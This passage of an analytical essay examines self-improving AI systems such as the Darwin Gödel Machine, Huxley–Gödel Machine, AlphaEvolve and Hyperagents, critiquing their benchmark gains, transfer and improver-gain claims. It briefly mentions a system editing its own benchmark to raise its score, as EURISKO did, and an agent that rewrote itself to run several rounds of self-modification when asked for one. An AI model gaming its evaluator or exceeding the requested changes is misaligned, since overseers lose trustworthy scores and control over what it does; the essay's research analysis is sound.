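| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
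| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which suggests that the changes were general repairs to clumsy tools rather than tricks for one benchmark.

The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less. With either Claude model, it solved only about three more of the 225 exercises than the starting agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* presents this as further evidence that the improvements generalize across models, which seems to overstate the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the starting scaffold, while o3-mini scored 14.2%. The search may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had with that scaffold and Claude didn't.

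Transfer between programming languages was better. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one that evolved on all of them. These tests were held out, so they are some evidence that the system is general, but only within programming.

### Catching up with human designs

Anthropic had already built a simple scaffold for the same upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the starting agent, it had a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It scored 49% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One obvious difference from the starting agent was the editing tool. Anthropic's engineers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives a piece of text that appears exactly once in the file and the text to replace it with, a rule the Darwin Gödel Machine also arrived at.

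The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers compared their best agent with OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. With the same base model and 200 tasks, OpenHands scored 51.0% and the evolved agent 50.0%. OpenHands isn't independent of Anthropic's human-built scaffold, since Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that it used Anthropic's published prompt unchanged, with an extra system message.

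So most of the 30-point gain came from catching up with Anthropic's scaffold. If the developers had started from that scaffold, their agent would probably have scored near 50% before the first iteration. Nobody ran that experiment, so it's unclear whether the search would have improved on that score.

Catching up still counts as self-improvement, since none of the definitions requires a system to beat its human competitors. The system also found these designs without anyone listing them for it, although its models may have learned about similar tools from their training data. The weak start matters more for claims about returns, because it guaranteed that large, already known improvements were available, and a system that starts at the frontier doesn't have these.

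The comparison on Polyglot is more favorable. The evolved agent far outscored Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had used the benchmark for over a year. But the usual Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the results of the hidden tests once and then try again. Agents in this comparison never saw those results, so the gap might have been smaller under the usual rules.

### Is a better coder a better self-modifier?

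The paper calls it a "key assumption" that higher benchmark scores indicate a better ability to self-modify. The argument is that the agent is a repository of code, so changing it is a coding task, and an agent that gets better at coding tasks should get better at modifying itself.

If this assumption holds, every rise in the score is also an improver gain, and a swap test is unnecessary.

Some changes clearly help with both. A tool that replaces one line is as useful for editing the agent's own code as for fixing someone else's, and the higher share of working agents is consistent with this. But self-modification also involves deciding what to change, which the benchmark doesn't measure. In these experiments, o1 made that decision using a prompt that people had written, so the agents could get better at making the requested changes but not at deciding what to request. *Hyperagents* (2026)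 identifies this fixed step as a limit on the system's recursion.

The benchmark also covered only a narrow part of coding. Of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, 153 came from Django, a web framework, 25 from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and 22 from Astropy, an astronomy library. The first 60 tasks, which determined most agents' scores, came only from Django and Sphinx. Skill at finding a bug in a large, mature library is probably related to skill at designing a coding agent, but is not the same skill.

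The runs weakly suggest that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that had scored below their parents. Always modifying the highest-scoring agent worked about as badly as never changing the improver. That result isn't conclusive, because always choosing the leader also reduces the variety of agents in the search.

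### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the problem in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They call an agent's capacity to lead to better agents its "metaproductivity". They found that high-scoring agents can have descendants that fail to improve, while weaker agents can start successful lines, and they call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". (Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine, is a co-author. The lead author is not the Wang who tested scaffold rewriting on Terminal-Bench.)

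Their alternative borrows the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. The clade metaproductivity of agent *a* is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a′*)], over every *a′* in the clade of *a*

Here *U*(*a′*) is the share of tasks that agent *a′* solves, and E is the average over all the ways the rest of the search might go. This version of the formula applies when the search ends by returning the agent with the highest *U*.

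Nobody can observe that average halfway through a search. The Huxley–Gödel Machine estimates it by adding up the test results of the whole clade and dividing the number of passes by the number of tests. Here is a small invented family, in which A and B are both children of the starting agent:

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 6 of 10 |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 |
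| B | Starting agent | 4 of 10 |
| B1 | B | 7 of 10 |
| B2 | B | 6 of 10 |
| B3 | B2 | 8 of 10 |

Agent A scores 60% and agent B scores 40%. Each has two children, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent. But A's clade passed 15 of 30 tests (50%), while B's passed 25 of 40 (62.5%). The Huxley–Gödel Machine would tend to choose B, because its changes have turned out better.

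The Huxley–Gödel Machine draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, based on its passes and failures so far, and modifies the agent whose clade gets the highest draw. The fewer tests a clade has had, the more its draws vary, so a clade that may only have been unlucky in a few tests can still be chosen over one with a higher measured rate.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley–Gödel Machine runs one test at a time, on whichever agent looks promising, and creates a new agent only when the number of existing agents is no more than *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

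Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that the system can repeat any test, that every self-modification uses the same amount of resources, and that proofs use none. These assumptions remove much of what made the original machine difficult. The theorem supports clade metaproductivity as the right target, but the actual system estimates it by averaging past results, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this estimate is close to the true value.

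### How well scores predict descendants

To test the assumption, Wang and colleagues used the finished family trees to find the highest score among each agent's descendants. They calculated how strongly this score correlated with the number each system had used to choose parents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that number is the agent's own score.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the clade estimate so that it would not include any of the results it was meant to predict. They removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch that led to its best descendant. For B in the invented family, the best descendant is B3 at 80%, so they would remove B, B2 and B3 and predict from B1's 70%.

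| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley–Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more test results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own score correlated positively but weakly with its descendants' success. The highest of the four correlations would account for only about 16% of the variation. For A Self-Improving Coding Agent, which also selects by score, the highest correlation was 0.444. The clade estimate had a higher correlation in every comparison, though its lead on SWE-bench was small in the unweighted figures.

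This is the most direct test of the assumption, and it suggests that coding scores are at best a rough guide to self-improvement. But there are reasons to think that it exaggerates the mismatch:

- In any successful run, the starting agent has a low score and, by definition, the best descendant of all. Other early agents on the winning line are in a similar position. This pulls the correlation down even if better coders are better self-modifiers.
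- Scores are noisy. An agent that would solve 40% of all tasks has a standard error of about 15 points on a test of 10, and noise weakens any correlation.
- The clade estimate has an advantage in timing. It uses the results of an agent's other descendants, while the agent's own score is available before it has any.

A fairer experiment would give agents with a range of scores the same number of self-modification attempts each, then test the results thoroughly.

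Clade metaproductivity also may not measure skill at self-modification, because a new agent inherits its parent's code. If an agent that solves 60% of tasks makes a trivial edit, its child will also solve about 60%, and the clade will look productive even though the edit improved nothing. The estimate combines the quality of the code an agent passes on with the quality of the changes it makes. That's fine for choosing which agent to modify next, because both matter, but showing improver gain would take a swap test.

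### Results and compute

Wang and colleagues ran the two systems from the same starting agents, with 800 tests each. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a larger version of the open model Qwen3-Coder made the modifications and a smaller version solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
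| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The differences in score come to about two tasks on each benchmark, so they are weak evidence that choosing parents by clade produces better agents. The reductions in CPU-hours are much larger, at 58% on SWE-bench and 85% on Polyglot. But both systems ran the same number of tests, and Wang and colleagues attribute the reductions at least partly to asynchronous running, in which each processor starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last one. Asynchronous running has little to do with how well the system estimates an agent's potential.

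A larger run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests. It raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out the 93 tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same base model.

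In the closest comparisons with the same base model, both systems ended up within about a point of a good human design. This would be expected if the base model sets a limit on performance that a decent scaffold roughly reaches. But two cases don't establish that, and both systems started with scaffolds that left much room for improvement. For the larger run, Wang and colleagues had even removed the editing tool from the starting scaffold.

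Later transfer results for the Huxley–Gödel Machine were less encouraging. Liu and colleagues ran it on Polyglot and then tested its best agent on other benchmarks. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, the agent scored 13.3%, below the starting scaffold's 16.7%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, it scored 43.3%, up from the scaffold's 41.7%. Their run had only 200 tests, so a longer one might have done better.

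### What neither system can change

Both systems can rewrite the agent's prompts, tools and workflow, and some of these changes affect the improver. Wang and colleagues found, by reading the code, that one agent had rewritten itself to carry out several rounds of self-modification whenever it was asked for one round. This changed the improvement procedure, but they don't report how much it helped.

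Three parts stay as people made them: the base model's weights, the evaluator, and the outer search. The evaluator is a benchmark with fixed rules about which tests an agent takes. The outer search stores the agents and chooses which one to modify, and the agents cannot edit its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves changes to the outer search and to the model's training for future work.

The fixed evaluator is probably a strength, since a system that could edit its own benchmark could raise its score the way EURISKO's H59 did. The fixed search is a bigger limitation, because it includes parts of the improver that make a large difference. Liu and colleagues changed one such part by hand. In the Huxley–Gödel Machine, an agent modifies itself after looking at one failed task. In their version, the agent could also see a second task it had attempted, or another agent's attempt at the same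 task. Both versions started at 50.8% on Polyglot and used the same number of tests and new agents. The original reached 77.9% and the new version 93.2%. This was a single 60-task comparison, but the gap is large, and neither machine could have made this change to itself.

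## AlphaEvolve and the question of narrow gains

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it rather than rewriting its own code. Some of those programs help to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses, so AlphaEvolve benefits indirectly from its own improvements, each of which is small and specific. How much these gains count toward recursive self-improvement depends partly on how general an improvement has to be.

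### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The program can be very crude. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) mention functions that only return a constant.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a few steps, often thousands of times. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model responds with edits, each of which gives a piece of the parent's code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator, and adds promising programs to the database. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them, which helps when a full evaluation takes 100 hours of computing.

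A search that always edited the highest-scoring program could easily get stuck, so the database also keeps good programs that are unlike it. Its design draws on two older techniques. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, and the other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type. In tests on two problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when it gave the model the original program every time instead of building on earlier results.

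The improver mostly stays as people made it. One exception is an optional feature in which the model writes instructions for its own prompts and AlphaEvolve evolves those instructions in a second database. Turning this feature off made the results worse on a matrix-multiplication problem, so part of the improver probably gets better during a run. But the white paper doesn't describe a step that carries the instructions over to the next problem.

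Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, writes that the system's cycle "repeats recursively". Here "recursively" means only that each round starts from the results of the last, as in any evolutionary search.

### The gains that went back to Google

Novikov and colleagues report four improvements to Google's own computing.

| Program | Gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power | Recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then measurements after deployment |
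| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | Matrix shapes that the search hadn't used |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Review by the chip's designers |
| Attention kernel for running a trained model | 32% faster | Proof by human experts that it is correct for all inputs |

The scheduling rule is a few lines of arithmetic. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and the rule ranks machines so that this happens less often. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had already run in production for over a year.

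A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs on an AI chip. This one splits a large multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the gain is unrelated to AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

AlphaEvolve's simplification of the circuit matters less because other design tools independently found it later in the design process, so Google would have had it anyway.

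Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that Google now regularly uses the system to design its next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which had taken people months. Other changes cut the ratio of data written to data requested in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction reported in 2025 is still the most useful number for judging the self-improvement loop.

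Some outside users have had much larger gains. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models in three weeks, using nearly 6,000 candidate programs. The small gain for Gemini may therefore reflect how well Google's engineers had already tuned its training more than the limits of AlphaEvolve.

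### What a 1% saving adds to the next cycle

If training the next Gemini would otherwise take 100 days, the faster kernel would cut that to 99 or allow about 1% more computation in the same 100 days.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, that 1% is equivalent to 1.6 days of growth. The paper attributes about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms alone, which would take roughly 109 separate savings of 1% to match.

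The saving also doesn't compound by itself. Later models will train 1% faster than they would have without the new tile rule, for as long as the rule suits the hardware, but someone has to find another improvement to save a further 1%.

For the loop to be recursive, the saving would have to help find that next improvement. If AlphaEvolve finds one 1% saving per cycle for ten cycles, with no feedback, training time falls by 9.6% in total. If the computing power freed by each saving also makes the next saving proportionally larger, the total is 10.0%. That assumption is probably generous, since doubling the budget of a search rarely doubles what it finds. Even so, recursion would add less than half a percentage point to the gain from repetition alone.

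A gain could feed back through model quality as well as computing power. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so a better Gemini makes a better improver. But the 1% gain can account for only a tiny part of the difference between one Gemini and the next, and no swap test could realistically detect an effect that small.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1% saving, because it reduces the work needed for every later attempt. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel took days instead of several months, although the announcement says days instead of weeks. How much this speeds up development of the next model depends on how much of the work consists of tuning kernels, and on what the engineers do with the time saved.

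Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loops take months. They suggest strengthening the link by training the next base model on AlphaEvolve's output, so that the model learns to do unaided some of what now takes a long search. The feedback would then improve skill as well as speed, but in 2025 this was still a proposal.

### What people still chose

People chose AlphaEvolve's targets. Google's staff picked the scheduler and the kernels. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries, and advised on how to state them.

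Stating a problem well can take most of the effort. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The process in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) likewise begins with a programmer, who provides expert instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user also typically provides the evaluator.

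Google's engineers also limited how much damage a bad edit could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already confirmed can run the job. A bad tile rule can slow a multiplication but can't make its result wrong.

Finally, people decided what to deploy, and they still do with the commercial version. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

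Within a single run, AlphaEvolve meets the condition of autonomy from human selection because it uses scores to choose which programs to keep. The longer loop through Gemini is harder to classify, since a kernel can't affect the next model until someone puts it into use. To tell whether people were approving results or selecting among them, we would need to know how many Google turned down, which Novikov and colleagues don't report.

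### What "general" could mean

An improvement is general in one sense if it transfers to unseen tasks. The scheduling rule worked on workloads that the search hadn't used, and the tile rule worked on new matrix shapes. But both are extremely narrow. The tile rule is useful only for choosing tile sizes, however many shapes it handles.

"General" can also mean breadth across domains. AlphaEvolve looks impressive by that measure, but it was a broad tool to begin with. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The 2026 update adds a 30% cut in errors for a DNA-sequencing tool, and a model for electricity grids that now finds workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. But speeding up Gemini's kernel did not make AlphaEvolve better at DNA sequencing, beyond any benefit from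 the extra 1% of training.

A third possibility is to require only skill at AI research. This is much narrower than skill at everything, but it is the skill that produces the next system.

It is sensible to require transfer from a self-improving system because it helps rule out luck and benchmark tricks. For the improvement to be recursive, gains on the tasks where the system improved must transfer to the work of improving it further. Transfer to other tasks isn't required for recursion, but it affects how much the result would matter to everyone else.

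### Large gains under a fixed rule

AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much a system can improve through a narrow loop. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses this output to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, then trains the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

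*From AGI to ASI* notes that AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go with a fixed "genetic" setup, meaning the system's code and design. Only the network's weights changed.

AlphaZero has persistence and self-application, and a good claim to improver gain, since a stronger network produces better games to learn from. As with STaR, the fixed learning rule doesn't rule this out. But superhuman skill at chess didn't help with designing a better learning rule. It didn't even help with Go, because AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game.

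### Whether recursion needs general gains

The case for requiring general gains is that narrow loops run out of things to improve. Gemini's kernel is an example. If "23% faster" means 23% more work in the same time, each multiplication now takes about 19% less time. For that to save 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it, so even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

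Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records are similarly close to their limits, or at least hard to improve. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The improvers that AlphaEvolve builds can also be narrow. On many mathematical problems, it evolved search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning a nearly optimal answer. Each may have been the best improver for its stage. If an early program and a later one had both started from the original answer, as in a swap test, the early one might well have found the better answer.

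On this view, to keep going, a loop has to find new targets when the old ones run out and have a way to score them. *From AGI to ASI* warns that self-improvement may stall if evaluation can't keep up. This problem didn't arise with AlphaEvolve because people kept supplying targets and evaluators.

AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it went from random moves to superhuman play on one target with one evaluator. But in self-play the opponent gets stronger along with the player, so there is more to learn until play is close to perfect. Kernel optimization doesn't get harder this way as the solver improves, and few other engineering problems do.

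The main reply is that skill at AI research is enough, because research produces the other skills. A system that knew nothing about biology could still invent a better way to train models, and someone could use that method to train a model that was good at biology. AlphaZero's history supports this. Each trained network could play only one game, but the learning rule devised by DeepMind's researchers worked for three. A machine would not need to play any game well to be good at finding such rules.

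AI researchers could also help sustain progress if research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if the researchers are programs, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many after about 15 months. This would help much more with the thinking than with the experiments, which still need chips and time.

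The reply seems right that recursion doesn't require a system to be good at everything. However, it makes AI research sound like a single skill, when the work ranges from tuning kernels to deciding which ideas are worth a large experiment. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites Anthropic's report that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. AlphaEvolve has so far worked on the parts of research where results can be scored automatically.

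The parts of AI research that don't improve can limit how much the whole speeds up. If a system did half of the research 100 times faster and left the other half to people working at their usual speed, the whole would go slightly less than twice as fast. Speeding up the system's half further would barely change that.

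## Hyperagents and the editing of the improvement procedure

A part that never improves can limit a self-rewriting agent, just as it can limit a research program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrote their own code, but a separate model with a human-written prompt determined what they should change. *Hyperagents*, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues at Meta and several universities, describes a system that can also edit the procedure for choosing changes.

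### The regress of improvers

If a fixed improver can only rewrite an agent's prompts, the agent will never get a new tool, however long the improver runs. Engineers could write a second program that edits the improver and gives it new abilities, such as the ability to write tools. But the second program is also fixed, and if it can only add abilities from a list that people wrote, progress will stop at the end of the list. A third program could extend the list, but it would have limits of its own. Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress, because each new level moves the limit without removing it.

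Kirsch and Schmidhuber had described a similar problem in neural networks in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022). A system can learn its own learning algorithm, but people usually have to design the method it uses to do so. Their solution was a network that modifies itself, including the way it makes modifications.

The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids the regress because changing an agent is a coding task, and its agents practice coding. That overlap doesn't help much in other fields. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

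### One editable program

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task solver and an improver. The improver can edit any of the program's code, including its own, so in principle it can remove its own limits without another program to edit it. The system keeps an archive of hyperagents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and each hyperagent chosen as a parent writes its own successor.

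STOP's improver also rewrote itself, but STOP scored each version on how well it improved other programs, whereas a hyperagent's score depends only on its task solver. If two hyperagents have equally good solvers and one has a much better improver, the system is at first equally likely to pick either as a parent. The one with the better improver gets an advantage only once its descendants score well.

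The starting hyperagent is simple. Its task solver makes one call to the base model and returns the answer. Its improver has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the code. The program also receives the location of earlier test results, but the prompt doesn't mention them. Zhang and colleagues kept the program simple to avoid narrowing the range of possible improvements. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on their released code, does the same.

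### What the system can and cannot edit

| Editable, in both the solver and the improver | Fixed in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The base model |
| Tools | The tasks |
| Memory and logs | The evaluator |
| Error handling and the code that reads the model's answers | The rule for choosing parents |
| The number and order of calls to the model | The number of iterations and the time limit for each |

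So part of the regress remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, notes that the experiments fall short of full openness because the tasks, parent selection and evaluation are fixed. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, and that their system moves the boundary far outward.

In a side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the system soon replaced it with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that favors options that have scored well or rarely been tried. The average test score on two kinds of task was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the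 system can edit the rule, but not that doing so helps.

### Results in three domains

The paper reports the median of five runs for each experiment. On the Polyglot programming exercises, 80 iterations raised the score from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had finished four points higher on both sets of tasks with the same models, though it had also started higher on the full benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a flaw in how the system set up these exercises. The developers confirmed the flaw, but it is unclear whether the models in these runs benefited from it.

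The system worked on two other domains together, in runs of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing so that a learning algorithm can train it. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test task was to get its body as high off the ground as possible.

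| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The robot result is a good example of transfer to a new task. The obvious reward function rewards height, which leads the robot to stand as tall as it can. Most of the evolved agents wrote functions that trained it to jump, although they had worked only on walking tasks before.

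The paper-review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the base model couldn't judge papers. At one point during a run, an agent accepted 99% of the papers and judged 49% of them correctly, so an agent that gave the same valid answer every time would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgment is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

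The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significantly worse than Hyperagents in either domain. This suggests that the editable improver mainly saved people the work of adapting the improvement instructions to each domain.

### Why the fixed improver did so badly

The difference between an editable and a fixed improver was statistically significant in both domains. With a fixed improver, the median paper-review score stayed at zero. Taken alone, these results look like strong evidence of improver gain.

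But the fixed improver was the starting one, whose prompt didn't mention the test results. Unless it read them, it had little chance of detecting that its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right received no further testing in either domain, so a formatting problem in paper review could also hold back progress on the robot. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed instruction step, but that step supplied a score report and a log of the agent's work, and the system reached 0.590.

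The editable improver soon began to read the results. It also wrote code to track scores across generations and recorded its conclusions in a memory file. It noted in one entry that generation 55 had been 63% accurate but too harsh, and in another that generation 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, with accuracy falling to 52%. The improver then wrote stricter rules for rejection. Nobody had asked for these features, but most engineers would have included something like them from the start.

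Preventing changes to the improver seems to reduce performance much less when the starting improver is better. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes another self-editing agent, whose starting improver already reads records of earlier attempts. Keeping that improver fixed lowered the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another.

A fixed improver can also fall behind because the code it edits changes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzes the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs. When the starting agent made every edit, the share of edits that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. When agents edited themselves, it rose from 43% to 55%. So part of the gap between the two kinds of run may arise because the fixed improver's edits fail more often as the code becomes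 less familiar to it.

A system can also have an editable improver and never edit it. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Hyperagents on six games. The system was allowed to change all of its code, but none of the changes it kept affected the improver. Any gains in those runs therefore came from ordinary self-improvement.

Xu and colleagues then applied the same method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed the improver to change itself. In three versions of this experiment, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes that survived were to the improver. In a combat game, the original scaffold scored 0.751. Self-editing raised the score to 1.326 with an editable improver and 1.207 with a fixed one, so the gain with the fixed improver was about four-fifths as large. The main Hyperagents run had scored 1.433 on the same game without changing its improver.

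### Improvement@k

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver separately, using a measure they call improvement@k. They give an improver a starting task solver and let it produce *k* new ones, by editing either the original or its descendants. The improver itself stays frozen. Then

imp@*k* = *U*(*A*\*) − *U*(*A*),

where *A* is the starting solver, *A*\* is the best of the new ones, and *U* is the score on held-out test tasks. If the starting solver scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new solvers scores 0.55, then imp@50 is 0.35. The researchers pick the best solver by its score on a separate validation set, so a lucky test result can't decide the choice.

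A swap test compares two improvers that start from the same solver and get the same number of attempts, *k*. Its main weakness is that it doesn't match their computing budgets, because an evolved improver may call the base model many more times per attempt than the original does, up to the time limit.

The same gain can also mean different things at different points on the scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is often harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. This matters less when both improvers start from the same solver, but it makes a large gain from a very low score hard to interpret.

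### The transfer test

The transfer test measured whether improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics would also work on mathematics grading. The new task was to grade a proposed solution to an Olympiad problem with 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A grade counted as correct if it matched the human experts' grade.

Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations. A child's gain counted at 60%, a grandchild's at 36%, and so on, and they averaged the results. If an agent scored 0.50, its two children 0.60 and 0.55, and its one grandchild 0.70, its growth score would be

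(0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.054.

This resembles the Huxley–Gödel Machine's clade estimate, but it measures descendants' gains over the ancestor instead of the family's overall success rate. An agent therefore gets no credit for descendants that merely inherit its good code.

They then ran four variants of the test on mathematics grading, with 50 attempts per run. They transferred both parts of the hyperagent, only one or the other, or neither, and used the starting version of any part they didn't transfer.

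| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task solver only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The improver-only version is good evidence of improver gain, and better evidence than the comparison of whole runs, because the old and new improvers began with the same solver, so the new one had no advantage from familiar code. The new improver succeeded in all five runs, in a domain that was not used to select it.

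It is less clear how much better the improver had become. As in paper review, the starting solver scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format. According to notes the system wrote for one of its later graders, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly right, a solver that gave every solution the full 7 points, in the correct format, would score about 0.35. More than half of the 0.630 could therefore come from fixing the format.

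The individual results fit this explanation. Of the 20 runs, nine gained 0.19 or less and eleven gained 0.54 or more. There seems to have been one obstacle, and once an improver got past it, the base model could already grade fairly well. The test may mostly measure whether an improver checks the results and identifies what is wrong.

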